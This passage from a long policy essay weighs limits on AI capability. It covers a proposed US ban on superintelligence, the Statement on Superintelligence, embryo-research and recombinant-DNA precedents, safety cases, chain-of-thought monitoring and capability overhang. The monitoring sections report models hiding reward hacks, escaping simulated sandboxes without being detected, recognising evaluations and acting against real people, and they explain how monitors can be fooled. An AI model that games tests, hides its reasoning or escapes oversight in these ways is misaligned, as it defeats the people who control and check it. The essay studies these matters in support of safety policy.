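One American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines two of these endings. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, September 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence unusually broadly. The definition includes any AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The permanent ban might therefore apply to models not far from today's, or even to some that already exist.

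No Congress can stop a later one from repealing a law, so a "permanent" ban in an ordinary statute would last only until enough legislators voted to end it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a limit that could later be lifted is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments would lift only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

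The signatories include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures.

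The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing for Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban and "not a call for a temporary pause". Both descriptions fit the wording. Superintelligence would be forbidden from the first day, as in a ban, but developers could build it once they met the conditions, as with a new medicine. The prohibition would be temporary only if someone could meet those conditions.

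DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* (2026), a guide for student debaters, argues that the Statement amounts to a permanent ban because nobody could meet its conditions for lifting the prohibition. Scientists cannot agree that superintelligence is controllable without evidence, and they may be unable to get that evidence without building it, which the prohibition forbids. Public support might never come either, since many people still oppose nuclear power and genetically modified food decades after scientists concluded that they were safe.

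Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House and has since joined OpenAI, made a related objection soon after the launch in a debate with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, in a confined setting, to find out whether it was safe. Under a prohibition, only an officially approved group could do that, which would give it a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. Ball considers such a monopoly dangerous in itself.

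In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever". Ball objected to the condition of waiting until superintelligence is proven safe. This surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball has a point. A conditional ban requires someone to find out whether superintelligence is safe, which a permanent ban does not, and the Statement doesn't say who would do that.

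Tegmark replied that other industries already manage this. A drug company does not have to prove that its product could never hurt anybody. It measures the benefits and side effects, and independent experts decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms. He would ask the same of AI companies, with stricter standards for more powerful systems. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, also doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Statement's wording allows this, since the signatories ask for consensus and do not mention proof.

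That deals with the demand for certainty, but the comparison with medicine partly supports Ball. A drug company makes a drug and tests it on volunteers before the regulator approves it. If the first test of a superintelligence could end in disaster, nobody can run that kind of trial. Researchers would instead have to collect evidence from weaker systems that the prohibition allows, and argue that it carries over to stronger ones. Scientists might reach a consensus that way, although nobody knows how far such evidence would carry over. So the scientific condition looks very hard to meet but not impossible. Tegmark talks as if he expects the prohibition to end. He told Ball that building superintelligence safely in 20 years would be much better than sprinting to build it in three.

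Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's poll thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. DebateUS describes the same 64% as people who either want to wait for proof of safety or think nobody should ever build superintelligence. People who want to wait could change their minds when the evidence arrives, but those who say "never" might not, and the combined figure does not show how many of them there are.

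The Statement also does not specify who would decide when either condition has been met. A government that adopted it would have to choose who decides and how much agreement counts as "broad", and those choices could easily determine whether the ban was short or effectively permanent.

### Would a permanent limit be a disaster?

Nick Bostrom has argued that humanity could suffer a catastrophe as serious as extinction without anybody dying. In a 2013 paper in the journal *Global Policy*, he defined an existential catastrophe as one that wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. One kind is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or collapse repeatedly.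 It might also stop advancing, perhaps with people living in considerable comfort.

If nobody ever lifted a ceiling on AI, humanity could lose most of the value it might otherwise create, and the people living under the ceiling might not notice the loss. Most of that value lies in a long future with far better technology than today's, which people could not develop without AI above the ceiling.

Some people will reject the starting point, because they think a million more years of healthy, free and fairly ordinary human life would be a splendid result, not a catastrophe just because it could have been grander. The second step is also uncertain. People with good narrow tools might reach the same technology more slowly, and a delay of a few centuries matters little over a million years.

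The more practical reply is that a limit can be lifted next year, but extinction cannot be undone, and neither perhaps can a handover of power to AI. Bostrom himself stressed in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure what to aim for should value keeping their options open. Economists call this option value, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 if it goes well and −100 if it goes badly, that the chance of its going well is 80%, and that never building it is worth 0. Launching now is worth

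0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

Now suppose that after waiting ten years, people would know whether launching would go well. They would launch only if it would, and the value of that outcome would have fallen to 90 because many people would have died in the meantime. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is more than launching now is worth.

Waiting loses this advantage if the limit is too likely to become permanent. If s is the chance that people never lift the limit, even after learning that superintelligence would go well, the value of waiting falls to 72 × (1 − s), which is below 60 once s is more than about one in six. The example also overstates the value of waiting, because ten years of study would not really settle the question. Anyone who defends a limit as reversible therefore has to show that people could lift it.

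It is hard to make a limit permanent. A ban with even a 1% chance of being repealed each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a millennium. An ordinary law is therefore unlikely to cause permanent stagnation. The danger would come from enforcement so strong that later generations could not lift the limit, such as an unaccountable world authority or an AI instructed to keep it in place. Anyone who wants a ban to last forever would need something close to that kind of enforcement.

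### The 14-day rule on embryo research

The closest thing to a tested example comes from biology. Scientists may study human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation and then have to stop. (The match with Anthropic's waiting period is a coincidence.)

The question became urgent in 1978, when the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England. In 1979 an ethics board advising the American government suggested a 14-day limit on embryo research, but the government never acted on it. A British committee set up in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. At about 14 days, a faint line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body's axis will form. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. But the committee accepted that development is continuous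 and that no single stage matters more than the others. It wanted a precise limit largely to calm public anxiety.

In February 1985, members of Parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set a legal limit of 14 days and created an authority to license laboratories. The firm limit probably helped to win people over, because supporters could point to exactly where the research would stop. At least a dozen countries adopted the same limit in laws or guidelines. The case should encourage anyone who thinks that "strong public buy-in" can never come.

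For decades the rule barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York reached 12 to 13 days, then ended their experiments to stay within the limit. Almost at once, people began calling to change the limit. Warnock thought this was too early, partly because she believed a fixed barrier stops people from sliding down a slippery slope.

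In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its prohibition on growing embryos past 14 days. It asked national academies and regulators to lead a public discussion, without proposing a new limit, and said that review committees could consider longer experiments case by case where they were legal and had broad public support. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023. Britain's regulator backed the same figure in November 2024, but only Parliament can change the British limit.

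The rule had no end date or release condition, so it was formally permanent. People followed it for decades and began to argue about moving the limit once it prevented scientists from doing something they could do. An AI ceiling set far above today's models might also go unchallenged at first, but that would be little evidence of whether developers would obey it once they could exceed it.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

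Molecular biologists once paused a line of research for a much shorter time. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They wanted the pause to last until researchers had either assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Either condition was enough, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence requires both of its conditions. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The American government issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

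Both cases show that scientists can stop at an agreed point, but conditions were far easier than they are in AI. A 14-day limit is easy to measure, whereas nobody has an equally clear measure of AI ability. Money also mattered less. Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium had ended, while the companies that an AI limit would restrain are already among the most valuable in the world. Berg's colleagues could also study dangerous molecules in weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, which gave them the evidence they needed before relaxing the rules. Nobody knows how to weaken a superintelligence in that way and still learn how the full-strength version would behave.

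The consequences of cheating differ even more. If a laboratory had secretly kept an embryo until day 20, a court could have punished the scientists and the rule would have survived. If a developer secretly trains an AI far above the limit and loses control of it, the limit may become impossible to enforce.

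## What would have to be shown before the limit is raised?

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor tests live, and review how it designs them before resuming. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most testing.

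This is a small and unusually clear example of a release condition. But all three items are tasks for AISI, which could complete them without knowing whether the next agent would behave well. A condition for raising a limit on AI ability has to concern what people can show about the model, which is much harder to write down.

### The conditions on offer

Altman and Brockman would raise the limit as human ability grows and as people become more confident in safety techniques. Confidence alone is a poor condition, because people can become more confident without learning anything. A developer whose models have caused no disaster for a year will probably feel more confident, even if it was just lucky. Someone has to replace this condition with a test, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how a developer would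 pass one.

Pachocki's call for a concrete milestone in monitoring is more specific. His example, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. Engineers could build one, and other people could try to break it. The milestone still needs a required level of performance, since anybody could call a new monitor a successor. Pachocki doesn't give figures, but the new monitor might, for example, have to catch 99% of sabotage attempts by a model that is trying to hide them, with false alarms on less than 1% of honest work.

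He also wants developers to agree on how to attack each other's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A short one for an AI agent that does research might run as follows:

1. A monitor reads everything the agent writes and does.
2. In tests, the monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage.
3. The agent cannot tell these tests from real work.
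4. After an alarm, the agent stops until a person has reviewed it.
5. So the agent is very unlikely to do serious damage.

Laying the argument out like this helps reviewers find its weak points. If the third claim is false, the 95% means little. Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow when one undetected act of sabotage could be disastrous.

In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but AI developers have no comparable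 theory of how a model will act in situations unlike its training, so most of their evidence has to come from observing models. Pachocki doubts that they will find such a theory soon without help from more powerful AI.

### What a chain of thought can reveal

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before it answers or acts. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The agent writes that the tests check only one output file, so it could put the expected answers there and leave the program broken. The finished code might look fine, but anyone who reads the chain of thought can see what happened. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) explains that the reader is usually another AI model, because people could not keep up.

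*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can reveal its intentions. First, the usual kind of language model can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. A sufficiently complicated plan should then leave a written trace. Second, models often reason in writing even when they don't need to. This habit is the weaker protection because further training can change it.

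The group, which included researchers from competing companies, recommended chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. Developers could adopt designs that reason without words. Long training that rewards only results could turn a model's written reasoning into shorthand that people can't read. And if developers penalise a model for writing "I will cheat", it may learn to cheat without writing so.

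OpenAI has tried to avoid that last mistake by rewarding results without grading the reasoning. Pachocki says the company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly for this purpose, because showing it would have put the company under pressure to clean it up.

Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that rewarded the model partly for its reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Grading the reasoning is therefore a likely cause of the increase, although we cannot tell from one small run how large the effect would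 be elsewhere.

### Is written reasoning becoming less reliable?

The early measurements were fairly reassuring. For OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, researchers used three kinds of test. In some they changed the model's instructions, for instance by adding a hint, and asked whether a monitor could see the effect in the reasoning. Others tested whether the monitor could tell how the model had reached its answer, or whether the result had some property such as hidden sabotage. The metric, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

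g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that raises the alarm every time catches everything, clears nothing and scores zero.

Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor, and monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and final answers. *Monitoring monitorability* (2025) reports that asking the model follow-up questions also helped. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models still struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought.

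By November the company's researchers were more pessimistic. Pachocki and colleagues followed monitorability through a model's life cycle, looking separately at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models. They tracked two proxies. The first, ability without a chain of thought, is how well a model solves problems when it writes no reasoning, which bears on necessity. The second, controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. A model that does this well could leave out anything that would reveal misbehavior.

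Lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call silent reasoning and control imperfect proxies, since a model that can hide its reasoning may never do so, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

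Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several of the properties that make AI monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes.

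In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

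Monitoring therefore still works, and AISI expects it to remain useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But because of the trend, a release condition needs to measure each model against a fixed standard. If each model were compared only with the previous one, monitoring could slowly fail while every model passed.

The decline in monitorability may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output, so that someone reading the reasoning can better predict what the model will do. They tested it on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable during earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. The stage needs no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. But a reader could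 still predict an action from the reasoning without learning the motive. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes helps too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports gains early in the training of two small models, though the gains depended on the training data.

Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity, which might become the successor he has in mind. Until something like this works, developers have to rely more on alignment itself. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. But monitoring is also one of the main ways to find out whether a model is aligned.

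### Testing below the limit, deciding above it

All of this evidence comes from models that already exist. If the limit were 100 on some scale, developers would have to infer from weaker models how a model scoring 110 would behave. A ban on superintelligence would create the same problem. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says that even if resuming were safe, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, and nobody is likely to find out soon.

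The problem is smaller if the limit applies only to releasing a model or using it inside the company. A developer could then train the stronger model in isolation and test it directly. But the developer would have to build the dangerous model first and rely on the isolation to hold, and agents got out of test environments more than once in 2026.

Small steps also help, because going from 100 to 102 takes less guesswork than going from 100 to 150 and lets developers check their guesses. Before training the new model, they could write down what share of planted sabotage they expect the monitor to catch. If they predict 93% and measure 92%, their next prediction deserves a little more trust. If they measure 60%, they should stop. A release condition could require several accurate predictions in a row.

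Predictions that have been accurate for a while can suddenly fail. The jump from six to 40 minutes of silent mathematics is one example. draganover also mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, a new design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Predictions based on an older design could easily miss such a change, even if the new model were only slightly more capable overall.

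Some behaviour may not appear below the limit. A model with bad goals has every reason to behave well if it cannot evade its monitor, so its good record is weak evidence about how a more capable successor would behave if it could. Researchers can partly address this by testing, below the limit, whether a monitor can supervise a model more capable than itself. If a monitor that scores 80 on a capability scale can reliably supervise a model that scores 100, a monitor that scores 100 may be able to supervise a model that scores 120. This inference assumes that a 20-point gap means the same thing at both levels, which no existing scale guarantees.

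Test results are weaker evidence about a model that can recognise when it is being tested. In one test before release, according to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. A model that wonders whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not measure deception.

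Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its work when it detected no monitoring. They use a test that exposes 90% of such models. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2.4%. Now suppose that such a model would detect the test nine times out of ten and work normally during it. The test would then expose only 9% of these models, and the same result would lower the chance only to about 18.5%.

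### Can people become more able by using AI?

OpenAI's other general condition, growth in human ability, avoids some of these problems because researchers can test people directly. But much of that growth will probably come from AI assistants. Even if the parties count only help from approved models, they still have to decide whether people have improved at anything that matters for control.

Control depends on checking AI-written work. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the work and asking reviewers to find them. If reviewers found 30% of the errors alone and 90% with an approved assistant, that would look like a threefold improvement. But the assistant may share a blind spot with the model under review, and reviewers who have come to rely on it could then miss errors they would once have noticed.

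A fair test would therefore include trials in which researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to mislead. If reviewers still found 70% of the errors, they would have become much better at checking AI, but if they found only 20%, they would have become worse at it, even if they got through much more work on an ordinary day. Growth in human ability can serve as a condition for raising the limit if it means a measured skill of this kind, because a scientist who publishes five times as many papers with AI is not necessarily better at noticing when the AI misleads her.

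### Raising the limit too early or too late

No test will be perfect, so whoever decides will sometimes be wrong. Let p be the chance that raising the limit would end in disaster, E the cost of that disaster, and D the cost of holding the limit for another year when raising it would have been safe. Raising it has the lower expected cost when

p < D ÷ (D + E)

If a disaster would cost 99 times as much as a needless year of waiting, the limit should go up only when p is below 1%. (This treats the year's delay as avoiding the disaster, which is generous to waiting.)

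A disaster could harm everyone, including people who never used AI and had no say. A needless delay would harm patients who would have had better treatment, the developer's shareholders, and perhaps the victims of attacks that a stronger model could have stopped. Pachocki regards defence against other AI as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but he adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

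A company can gain from taking a risk that society should refuse. Suppose a year's delay would cost the company $5 billion and society $100 billion, while a disaster would cost society $50 trillion. The company can lose at most what it is worth, say $500 billion. By the formula, it gains from going ahead at any risk below about 1%, while society should accept only a risk below about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but no company can pay for a disaster that costs a hundred times its value.

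A regulator left to itself, by contrast, may well wait too long to raise the limit. Officials will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a catastrophe. They are much less likely to be blamed for the patients who will die because a safe model was held back, since the families will never know that it could have led to a treatment.

### Who should decide?

The developer knows most about its own models. OpenAI, for example, discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some released models during training, which it tries to avoid. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this by using the models. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the damage was probably slight. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern raised by the incident. The remaining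 20% is a good argument for outside review, since a company has little reason to look for flaws in evidence that reassures the public about its own models.

If outside evaluators can see the evidence, they can judge whether it supports the developer's claim. Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data so that others could run the tests. But evaluators also need the model's raw reasoning, which companies may hide from ordinary users. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to this reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

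Even with full access, evaluators can only estimate a risk, and they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should run. A government can decide that, and it can force a company to open its records or stop training, but it usually lacks staff who understand the models. AISI has such staff, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any wish to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, but an evaluation just before deployment would come too late for a limit on training.

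Most members of the public cannot tell whether a monitor catches 95% of sabotage or 99%, but they can judge whether earlier cures are worth a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster, and they would live with the result. This suggests dividing the decision. A legislature would set the acceptable risk before anyone knew which company stood to gain. The developer would write the safety case, outside evaluators would try to break it, and a public agency would decide whether it met the standard and publish its reasons. If the evidence were too weak to decide, the limit would stay where it was.

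## What would a temporary ceiling change?

A ceiling has no effect until some developer would otherwise have gone past it, so a temporary ceiling may expire before it has stopped anyone.

### When would a limit begin to bind?

OpenAI's perplexity scores allow a rough estimate for one company. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham plotted the log-perplexity of OpenAI's 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

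Suppose the limit is 0.70, and take as a starting point the recent model that scores about 0.76. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach the limit after

(0.76 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years

or a little under five months. Counting from late November 2026, when Pachocki published the scores, that is April 2027. At the old rate it would be the summer of 2029.

If developers had adopted a six-month ceiling at 0.70 on 1 December 2026, it would have constrained OpenAI for only about the last six weeks. A ceiling at today's level would constrain developers immediately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider such a rule: nobody trains a model with lower perplexity than existing models for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

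The April date is uncertain. The steeper line covers only about nine months, and the ratio between the two rates ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. At four to ten times the old rate, the limit would be three to eight months away. OpenAI also admits that it used a small amount of text for its measurements, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. The fall could slow as scores approach their unknown floor, or speed up, since Pachocki thinks AI may help produce a burst of new training methods as early as 2027.

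gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research to chips it had not yet put to full use. If that is right, the fast rate is partly a one-off, and OpenAI would take longer to reach 0.70. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had never flattened out. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so these figures don't show when Anthropic would reach the same limit.

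### A two-year limit on pretraining alone

Now suppose that developers agree not to lower perplexity any further for two years, but remain free to improve everything else. The best model scores 100 on some ability index today, and without the limit the best score would rise by 10 points a year, to 120. Ivanov estimated, from open-weight models, that ability at a fixed perplexity grows at 52% of the full pace. Under the limit, the gain over two years would then be

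0.52 × 10 × 2 ≈ 10 points

instead of 20. With his interval of 35% to 75%, it would be between 7 and 15 points.

After two years under the limit, the best model would therefore be about as capable as it would have been after one year without it. The delay would be about a year, or 6 to 16 months across the interval. This result doesn't depend on the figure of 10 points, which is on the low side. The best score that Epoch AI lists rose by about 14 points between March 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, the best score would rise by about 15 points over two years with the limit and 28 without it, so the delay would still be about a year.

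The example assumes that everyone obeys, that both rates stay constant and, most importantly, that an estimate from open-weight models also applies to the leading closed ones. Ivanov is not sure that it does. OpenAI's history suggests that the limit might delay progress by less than a year. The company did not progress slowly from 2023 to late 2025, yet nearly all its progress came from post-training and reasoning, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

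But reasoning models were a new invention, and developers can't count on another advance that large. Open-weight developers may also have improved partly by training on the output of stronger closed models, which doesn't help a company that already has the strongest model. Both are reasons to think the limit might gain more than a year.

### What builds up while the limit lasts

What happens after a temporary limit ends depends on overhang, the capability developers could quickly reach because chips, methods and data kept improving during the limit. Anthropic raised this issue in its reply to Pachocki. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that companies could use the period of the limit to find better ways to train models.

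Companies would keep buying chips, because they need them to serve customers and do post-training. If the number of chips they own doubled every year, they would have four times as many after two years.

Developers would also get more out of each chip. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public training methods and public training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 3.5 times every two years. With four times the chips, developers could put about 14 times as much effective computing power into their first big training run after the limit.

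That figure is only illustrative, since Patel and Han's runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, probably less than a millionth of what training a frontier model takes. But the calculation gives a rough idea of what a broader limit would achieve. If governments also froze the stock of chips, the factor would fall from 14 to 3.5. If they somehow stopped work on methods as well, better training text alone would still give a factor of about 2.3. Collecting and cleaning text would be the hardest part to stop, because it doesn't require training a frontier model.

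The size of the jump would be hard to forecast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. Researchers barred from large runs would overlook some of these methods, and the overhang would be smaller as a result. Other methods would prove far more useful than the small tests suggested, and developers would learn this only after the limit ended.

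The table extends the two-year example by four months, about as long as a very large training run takes. It assumes that lifting the limit all at once lets developers catch up completely in those four months. In the stepwise case, the parties raise the limit slowly enough that ability grows by 15 points a year.

| Policy | Score after two years | Score four months later |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 | 123 |
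| Limit on pretraining, lifted all at once | 110 | up to 123 |
| Limit on pretraining, raised in small steps | 110 | 115 |
| All development frozen, including chips and research | 100 | 103 |

If the parties lift the limit all at once, ability could rise by 13 points in four months, about four times the normal pace. The delay would disappear, and people would have to deal with a year's worth of new abilities in that time. Lifting the limit in small steps would spread the same catch-up over about two years. A complete freeze leaves no overhang and delays everything by the full two years, but it requires the greatest sacrifice and is the hardest to enforce.

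If gw is right, OpenAI has already been through something like this by accident. Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. We would expect an overhang to produce two flat years followed by a sudden fall in loss. But Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's ability index nor METR's shows a matching break.

Three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer output. OpenAI may have relied on increasing that gain while its pretraining stood still. A released overhang might then look like steady progress on an index, because one source of improvement takes over from another. This is somewhat reassuring, although mathematics problems that had been open for decades were solved in the same year, and an average over many tests can easily miss a jump in one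 field.

### The dispute over whether pauses backfire

People were arguing about overhang well before any developer proposed a ceiling. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She complained that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She noted that societies had held back other valuable technologies, such as human cloning, and doubted that AI was a race anyone could win by hurrying.

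OpenAI took nearly the opposite view in February 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* favoured reaching AGI soon, partly because there would then be less of a "compute overhang" and later progress would be slower. The open letter asking for a six-month pause came out the next month, and no leading developer paused.

That September, Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would also slow alignment research, because alignment researchers learn by trying things on the best models available. She also argued that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, making progress faster afterwards, and that development would move to places with weaker rules.

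Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he would pause AI if it were up to him. He was less sure about a partial pause, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A limit on pretraining alone is a partial pause of this kind.

There was little evidence on whether delaying a technology leads to a sudden catch-up. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for cases in other technologies and found no clear example. OpenAI's two flat years may now be an example, though nobody intended them as a pause and rivals kept training throughout.

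AI now does a good part of AI research. During a limit, thousands of copies of a permitted model could work day and night on the next training method, so methods would probably improve faster than either side assumed in 2023. This strengthens the overhang argument against any limit that doesn't restrict research.

But Belrose's point about learning from the best models has become weaker. In 2023, researchers would have spent a six-month pause studying GPT-4, which could do little by itself. The models of 2026 have broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' computers. Researchers are a long way from understanding why, so they would have plenty to study under a temporary ceiling.

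### What is the time good for?

A lot of useful safety work doesn't need stronger models. Researchers can plant sabotage to test their monitors, repair flawed training environments, and try out methods like Bakker and Anwar's for making written reasoning more informative. New models now often replace the ones researchers are studying within months. Under a limit on pretraining, pretrained models would improve little, so a tool for reading a network's internal activity might stay useful for longer, although post-training would still change some of that activity.

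Some security work is quick. AISI needed about two months to tighten its test environment after its AI agents acted against real people. Protecting a whole company against spies takes longer, since it can mean new buildings, new hardware and checks on staff.

Making law is slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. American legislators would have much to settle even if they all agreed with Amodei's five-part outline. Mowshowitz describes disputes over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether a company that complies should still be liable for harm. He and Amodei both want states to be free to go further and liability to remain, but any legislator who disagrees can hold up the bill.

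Public deliberation may take longest. The Warnock committee needed two years to recommend the 14-day rule for embryos, and Parliament took another six years to make it law. A society would need more than six months to decide how far AI should exceed people, and finishing in two years would be quick.

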